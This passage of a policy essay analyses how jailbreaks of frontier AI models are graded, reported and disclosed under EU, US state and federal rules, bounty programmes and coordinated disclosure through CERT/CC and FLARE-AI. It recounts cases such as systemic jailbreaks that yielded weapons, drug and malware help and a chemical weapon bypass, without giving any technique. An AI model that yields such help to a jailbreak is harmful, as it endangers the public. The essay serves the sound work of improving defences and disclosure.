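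Companies that sign the Code must assess whether the model's total risk is still acceptable under their own criteria, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. If it isn't, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code contains no severity score for jailbreaks.

The Code doesn't specify a baseline for "acceptable". Companies must assess cyber risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but the Code doesn't say whether to compare against the barriers that existed before AI or those that remain given today's models. It lists studies of other models on the market as one way to gather information about a risk. A company could use such a study to argue that a jailbreak of its model lowers no barrier that GLM-5.3 hasn't already lowered. Companies can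 therefore use marginal reasoning when they estimate the risk, but it doesn't exempt them from the duty to resist jailbreaks.

The Commission can pressure a company that reasons too generously. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement, including model recalls, was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The evaluation group METR has drafted a sample policy based mainly on the Code. In a revision that also draws on SB 53, METR (2025) says it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore copy the sample, comply with most of the rules and still sell a model that METR considers too dangerous.

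### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as one.

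The order concerns how capable a model is, not how well its safeguards work. It contains no test for when a jailbreak justifies intervention, and it names no baseline. The capability threshold could be absolute, such as completing a certain simulated attack, or relative to the models already on sale. Outsiders can't tell which because the capability test is classified.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That directive needs no baseline, because breaking into a computer is a crime regardless of what other tools were available.

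The deadline for the classified test was August 1. Seven weeks earlier, the Commerce Department used export-control law to act against Fable 5. When it lifted the controls, it set no criteria for acting again. CISA's June 10 directive doesn't provide such criteria either, because it covers flaws in federal agencies' software rather than jailbreaks.

The federal government has shown that it can force a shutdown within hours, but it hasn't made clear what comparison would persuade it to do so. A developer that finds a jailbreak therefore can't look up how severe it would have to be for the government to step in.

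### Absolute hazard scales

One way to give developers a clear answer is to grade hazards as some other industries do, without comparing them with competitors'. The US Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how far away an uncontained release of radioactive material could do serious harm. Laboratories use four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that is similarly independent of other models.

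On such a scale, a jailbreak wouldn't change a model's category, because the category already assumes that the safeguards have failed. It would show that the containment required for that category isn't working, and a regulator could respond according to how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how large the gap in containment is. This is simpler than working out what attackers would have done without the jailbreak, and a company couldn't excuse a flaw by pointing to competitors that have the same one.

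The nuclear comparison fails in an important way. A second leaking reactor in the next town adds to the harm from the first, but a second jailbroken model often doesn't, because an attacker who already has help from one model may have no use for the same help from another. Grading each failure separately is right when the harms add up, but it exaggerates the total when they overlap.

Biosafety rules can also depend on what other sources of infection exist. After type 2 poliovirus disappeared from the wild, the World Health Organization asked laboratories to contain it much more strictly. The virus was the same, but a laboratory leak mattered far more once there was no other source of infection. Even a hazard scale may therefore need to account for alternatives. For AI, that would mean tightening the rules on a closed model when no open-weight model can match it, and perhaps relaxing them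 when one can.

Someone also has to set the threshold for each category. If every new frontier model falls in the top category, the scale no longer helps a regulator decide which flaws to deal with first.

### One finding under each rule

Suppose an outside tester jailbreaks a large developer's closed model and gets expert-level help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The help isn't in any book or on any website, but the best open-weight model gives nearly as much. Nobody has misused the jailbreak. For the last row of the table, suppose also that a regulator allowed companies to sell models with this ability only while no known technique could extract it.

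| Rule | Report to government | Mandatory fix | Suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | Only if the developer's own framework requires one | No power to order one |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, unless the new office adds a rule | Only if the developer's own framework requires one | No power to order one over a flaw |
| EU Code | Yes, if the flaw undermines the case for selling the model | Yes, if the risk is no longer acceptable | Possible, if a fix isn't enough |
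| Executive order of June 2 | No | No | No |
| Export controls | No published test | No published test | At officials' discretion |
| Invented hazard scale | Yes | Yes | Until the fix works |

The EU row depends on judgement. The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and lists near misses among the things that can undermine the case for selling a model. A good jailbreak found by a friendly tester arguably counts as a near miss. If it does, the company would have to reassess the risk and update the report it files with the AI Office.

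If the open-weight model were unavailable, the table's entries for the two states would stay the same, because neither state counts it as an alternative source. In Europe, the company would find it harder to argue that the risk was still acceptable. Finding the same instructions in a public textbook would change the results more. Both states would then exclude the risk, and a European company would have a much stronger case for doing nothing.

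Actual harm would matter most for reporting. If an attacker used the jailbreak to kill 100 people, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours in New York once its law is in force, 10 days under the EU Code and 15 days in California. If the attacker killed 20 people and injured nobody else, the EU deadline would still apply, but the two states' definition of a catastrophe probably wouldn't cover the attack.

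### Predictable rules and proportionate ones

A good enforcement rule lets companies know in advance what would violate it. SB 53 requires a state department to consider three criteria when it recommends changes to the law's definitions: whether developers can find out early if they are covered, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Lawmakers wrote these criteria for deciding who is covered, but they also work well for judging baselines. A frozen no-AI baseline meets all three fairly well. An open-weight baseline is easy for outsiders to check but changes with every release. The peer baseline does worst, because a company would have to know how well its rivals' current safeguards work.

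Fixed baselines also protect overall safety better. If three companies' models share a flaw and the law counts only the risk each model adds beyond the others, a regulator has no case against any of the companies.

The opposing argument is about proportionality, which the EU Code lists among its principles. An order to withdraw a model takes it away from all its honest users but may barely hinder attackers. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt. One company's model is so well guarded that only 10 of them can jailbreak it, and those 10 succeed 50% of the time. The other 90 use a rival's poorly guarded model and succeed 45% of the time. Without either model, attackers fall back on an open-weight model and succeed 30% of the time.

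| Action | Expected successful attacks | Attacks prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5 | – |
| Suspend the well-guarded model | 45 | 0.5 |
| Suspend the poorly guarded model | 32 | 13.5 |

Suspending the poorly guarded model prevents 27 times as many attacks as suspending the better-guarded one. But a regulator that acts on whichever jailbreak it hears about might well suspend the better-guarded model. Companies that pay outsiders to look for vulnerabilities will have more to report, and a jailbreak of a model famous for its security makes news. If regulators penalize discovered flaws without considering other models, they can therefore penalize the most careful company the most.

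This is a good objection to suspending one model over one flaw. It is weaker against fixed baselines in general, because a regulator could try the same attack on every comparable model and hold them all to the same minimum. In the example, the poorly guarded model would fail first. The regulator would then use comparisons with rivals to decide where to act, but would not accept the rivals' weakness as an excuse for any model.

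The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes about 1,560 people per group, so in most real cases neither side could show whether a jailbreak adds 5 points or none. Whichever side has the burden will therefore usually fail to meet it. If the developer must prove that attackers have an equally good substitute, it will usually have to fix the flaw, whereas if the government must prove that they don't, the model will usually stay available. The EU Code leans towards putting the burden on the developer, because it invokes the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a full assessment and makes companies justify their claim that the risk is acceptable.

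That burden is reasonable for a report or a repair, which do relatively little harm if the developer turns out to have been right. It is harder to defend for a worldwide shutdown. Before ordering one, a government should at least have to name the substitutes it considered and estimate, even roughly, how many attacks the shutdown would prevent. Neither the June 2 order nor the published reasons for suspending Fable 5 contains such an estimate.

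## How the baseline changes who is told about a flaw

A government can't estimate what a shutdown would prevent if nobody has told it about the flaw. State laws mostly require reports only after people get hurt, and officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from a phone call. Many researchers want AI developers to copy the software industry's more orderly routine, called coordinated disclosure.

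### The routine in software security

Whoever finds a vulnerability tells the affected company privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, and then publishes the details and takes credit for the discovery. According to the *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), the company commonly gets 30 to 90 days. The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, has required this process since April 2025.

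If several companies' products share the vulnerability, a neutral coordinator can contact them all, as CERT/CC has done since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre runs a platform for handling cases, issues the standard identifiers for vulnerabilities, and publishes notes that reach vendors, users and companies that build on the vendors' products. No single vendor controls the publication date, so none of them can suppress the finding.

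Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to publish details of vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software after 30 days if they are critical or high severity, and after 45 days otherwise, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. The wait is shorter for the worst vulnerabilities because users need to know about them to protect themselves.

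The usual argument for publishing software flaws, that users can then install a fix, mostly fails for a closed model because the developer repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. Publishing a jailbreak therefore helps attackers immediately. The benefits are less direct. Other developers can check for the same weakness, researchers can study it, and the public can see how well the safeguards work. Evidence that a jailbreak works is also awkward to handle, because it may include instructions for making a weapon. People who look for jailbreaks often break the developer's terms of use and lack clear legal protection.

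### Who accepts reports, and on what terms

Gleave wrote the essay on the failings of jailbreak disclosure with Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS. Both have a stake in the subject, because Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to no effect. The table gives their account of developers' programmes as of August 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

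| Developer and subject | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme, by application | Secrecy agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber | Channel open to anyone, for Fable 5 only | No payment and no secrecy agreement; publication once both sides agree on timing |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme, by application | Secrecy agreement that covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
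| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action and no way to describe the technique |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | None | Jailbreaks are outside its disclosure programme |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

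The essay slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic when it claims that people outside the bounty programme have no safe place to report a CBRN jailbreak. In its security bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from rewards but asked people to email them to a separate address. It is unclear what protection those people get. Anthropic promises in the terms never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but it also asks them to tell no third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing. Someone whose jailbreak works on both Claude and Gemini would have to guess whether either clause covers jailbreaks and, if so, which one applies. The newer cyber channel avoids this ambiguity by explicitly letting researchers tell other affected vendors.

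Secrecy is useful before a repair because anyone who reads about a working universal jailbreak can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that secrecy without an end date mainly protects the developer's reputation. Developers can reply, as software vendors can't, that variants of a repaired jailbreak may still work, so its details can stay dangerous for longer than those of a flaw in a patched server. That could justify withholding the technique from the public for a long time, but not from other developers whose models may have the same weakness. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic itself called for a process by which developers would disclose significant risks and remedies to each other.

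Google has said that it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The two authors answer that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about the repairs, a company should want to hear early about a problem that takes a long time to fix.

They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits. A record that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so answering an email may be legally riskier than ignoring it. If this guess about motives is correct, companies also have a legal reason to prefer the peer baseline, because a record of "no uplift over rivals" would look much better in court than "severe, not yet fixed".

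Developers grade the reports themselves, and in the CBRN programmes the people who submit them can't see the rubric. A researcher whose report gets a low grade therefore can't tell whether the developer found the output inaccurate, judged the technique too narrow, or decided that a rival's model would have given the same help.

### What the grade decides

Suppose a developer sorts flaws by uplift into three classes: under 10 percentage points, 10 to 30, and over 30. The table applies this policy to the flaw in the running example.

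| Decision | No-AI: 40 points | Open-weight: 20 points | Peer: 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty | Full | Partial | None |
| Repair | Starts at once | Within 30 days | With the next routine update |
| Who hears about it | Government and other affected developers | Other affected developers | Nobody outside the company |
| Earliest publication | After a tested repair | After 30 days | Any time |
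| Detail published | What the jailbreak yielded | Outline of the technique | Full technique |

The developer could defend each column, and nothing about the flaw differs between them.

Bounties so far have mostly rewarded breadth. Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $15,000 for an earlier round. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration model in a one-week public challenge, and four teams earned $55,000 between them.

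If bounties followed the peer baseline instead, a technique that worked on every company's model would earn nothing, though a criminal buyer would probably pay more for it than for one that worked on a single model. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid outlet may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

The grade also affects how quickly Anthropic responds and whether it notifies the government. Anthropic has promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It has also promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks, share the resulting safeguards for testing, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June 2 executive order. It didn't define "significant". If the term is based on the CJS scale, and rivals'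 models count as existing tools, then a flaw found in several companies' models could rate CJS-0 and never be reported to the government.

Disclosure can also change the grade, because the CJS scale counts discoverability. With the invented cut-offs used earlier, making the secret technique in the running example public would raise its rating by one level under all three baselines. A flaw therefore looks more urgent when its reporter is about to publish than when the reporter is cooperative. This describes the risk accurately, but it rewards reporters for threatening to publish. A developer could avoid this by basing the repair deadline on the rating the flaw would have if the technique leaked.

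Organisations that receive reports of AI flaws often don't know the reporter's plans for publication. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*. Recipients told the researchers that these plans are critical for deciding what to handle first, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme ask about them.

### One technique that works on several companies' models

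This has happened at least once. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which describes one technique that worked on eight companies' services and another that worked on seven. Both techniques could get models to help with subjects such as drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware.

CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and it published on April 25, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days' notice. The note names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft. According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it reproduces a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. For the other six companies on its list, the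 note records that CERT/CC had received no statement.

The CERT Coordination Center called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but added that their systemic nature increased the risk. Under the peer baseline, their systemic nature would make each company's flaw less severe, because attackers could use another vulnerable company's model instead.

The peer baseline can also mislead decisions about disclosure because it assumes that attackers already know the technique. In the earlier example of three companies that share a flaw, each company's flaw adds nothing for someone who knows the technique, because they can use it on the other two models. But someone who doesn't know it gets refusals from all three and falls back on an open-weight model, with a 30% chance of success instead of 50%. If a careless post teaches the technique to 200 such people and each makes one attempt, they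 will carry out 40 more successful attacks on average than they would have with the open-weight model, while a company relying on the peer baseline would have predicted no increase.

When a company decides whom to tell about a flaw and what to publish, it should count a rival's model as a substitute only if attackers can already get past that model's safeguards without exploiting the same flaw. Exploiting the flaw can't count, because the decision is about whether more people will learn how to do it.

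Joint notice works only if nearly everyone acts on it. Attackers need just one unrepaired model, so if n companies each have an independent chance p of repairing the flaw before publication, the expected fall in attackers' success is

pⁿ × 20 percentage points

| Chance that each company repairs in time | Three companies | Eight companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 95% | 17.1 points | 13.3 points |

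With eight companies, raising each one's reliability from 80% to 95% roughly quadruples the benefit. The formula assumes that the eight models are equally useful and that attackers can switch freely between them, so it overstates the damage one straggler does. Still, it suggests that a coordinator's most valuable work may be pressing the last company for a reply.

The last company to repair the flaw also makes it hard to choose a publication date. If everyone waits for that company, it can delay publication forever, but if the coordinator publishes on schedule, attackers learn where the technique still works. The coordinator could compromise by publishing in two stages. On the deadline, it would name the affected companies, describe what the technique yielded, and record which companies had repaired the flaw. It would release the technique later, or only to researchers who could show a need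 for it. This would put public pressure on slow companies without giving attackers instructions.

### When an open-weight model gives the same help

Early publication does much less harm if a jailbreak only gets a closed model to do what an open-weight model already does. Suppose the jailbroken model gives attackers the same 30% chance of success as the open one. If 200 people learn the technique and all of them could have used the open model, publication adds no successful attacks. If 50 of them lacked the skill or hardware to use it and would otherwise have worked without AI, with a 10% chance of success, publication adds about 10. Any such harm has to be weighed against the benefits of publication, which lets other developers check their models and lets honest users learn that the safeguards were weaker than advertised.

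A long secrecy agreement is hard to defend when a flaw is rated low. But the rating covers only the help that testers saw, while publication releases the technique, which may also work on harder tasks or on the developer's next model. Before publishing in full, a developer or coordinator should therefore test the technique on the most dangerous tasks the model can do, on other companies' best models, and on any successor close to release. If it fails on all of them, there is little reason to delay publication even 30 days.

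If a developer tells regulators that a jailbreak is minor because attackers can already get the same outputs from an open-weight model, it can't consistently tell the researcher that publishing the jailbreak would be dangerous. The exception is when the developer believes the technique can elicit more than the reported outputs, but then the low rating was premature.

The public may be unable to judge a finding that appears outside any reporting channel. In June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* could confirm little beyond the claim, the denial and the government's later order. A neutral tester could have checked whether the bypass worked and whether its output was already available elsewhere.

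### Getting one report to everyone affected

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. So the reporter has to contact each company, and the forms differ greatly. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports.

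Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one form into a standard report for many recipients. The form displays up to 30 fields, depending on the answers, and six are required. The reporter chooses recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators, and the tool preselects some based on the models the reporter marks as affected. The tool keeps no central copy of reports by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, the tool doesn't accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

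This design largely avoids the argument over baselines, since a company hears about a flaw because its model is affected, whatever the severity rating. But it depends on the reporter having tried other companies' models, which many won't have done. CERT/CC can help with this. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review reports sent through FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with other affected developers and with companies that build on their models.

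*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI at its release on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that is a much smaller commitment than acting on the reports submitted through it.

Developers can also tell each other about flaws privately, under an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely and to publish how much they use it. The exchanges are confidential, so members may be sharing even though there is no public evidence of it. A clearer limitation is that only five of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 note were Forum members that year. DeepSeek, Mistral and the company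 behind Grok were not, and attackers would have needed only one of those three to stay vulnerable.

The two authors propose several changes that developers could make now. Secrecy agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time. Programmes would run all year and cover both CBRN and cyber. Developers would publish their rubrics and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would include it. The rubric would also show which baseline the developer uses, if it specified which existing tools count.

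For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would do four things:

1. accept reports from users and researchers throughout the year, after checking who they are
2. grade every report against one rubric, with outside specialists to check the outputs
3. notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo
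4. pay and credit the researcher, and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them

They don't specify a baseline for the grades. A body that can reach every developer should grade a shared flaw by what a joint repair would achieve, which is 20 points for the three companies above. It should also keep the grade separate from the decision to notify, so a dispute over severity doesn't delay the warning.

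The clearinghouse would also have weaknesses. Developers would pay the bounties and help write the rubric, so they could press for lenient grades. Hackers and intelligence agencies would want its files. The clearinghouse would have no power over a developer that ignored it, unless a government made participation a condition of selling to public agencies or wrote the deadlines into law.

### A complaint from December 2026

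On December 5, 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not answered reports about a jailbreak. According to the article, *Anthropic* (2026), the researcher had found seven ways to get dangerous information from language models, including recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as resolved. But when the researcher retried one a few days before the company's stock market listing, the same prompts still worked.

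The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar. The complaint concerns one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note, which credits him with reporting it, and the Greek site iGuRu.gr links to his magazine article about the research. According to a summary of that article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), he calls for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. His campaign doesn't make the retest wrong, but it and the "newsbot" byline on the iGuRu.gr item are both reasons to want someone else to repeat it.

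If the account is accurate, the flaw was still open, or had reopened, more than a year and a half after CERT/CC told Anthropic about it. "Resolved" could have meant that Anthropic had blocked the most dangerous outputs and decided to tolerate the rest. The no-AI baseline would support tolerating petrol bomb recipes, which have been public for generations. It would support tolerating uranium enrichment advice much less clearly, depending on how far the advice went beyond a textbook. An outsider can't tell from the word "resolved" in a closed report which outputs Anthropic considered or what it compared them with.

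Anthropic's reporting channels also don't cover the complaint. The open channel from the summer covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and the security programme under which the company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days excludes jailbreaks. A short reply giving the rating, the baseline and the date of the last test would have taken Anthropic little effort, and would have let CERT/CC check whether the other seven companies' repairs had held.
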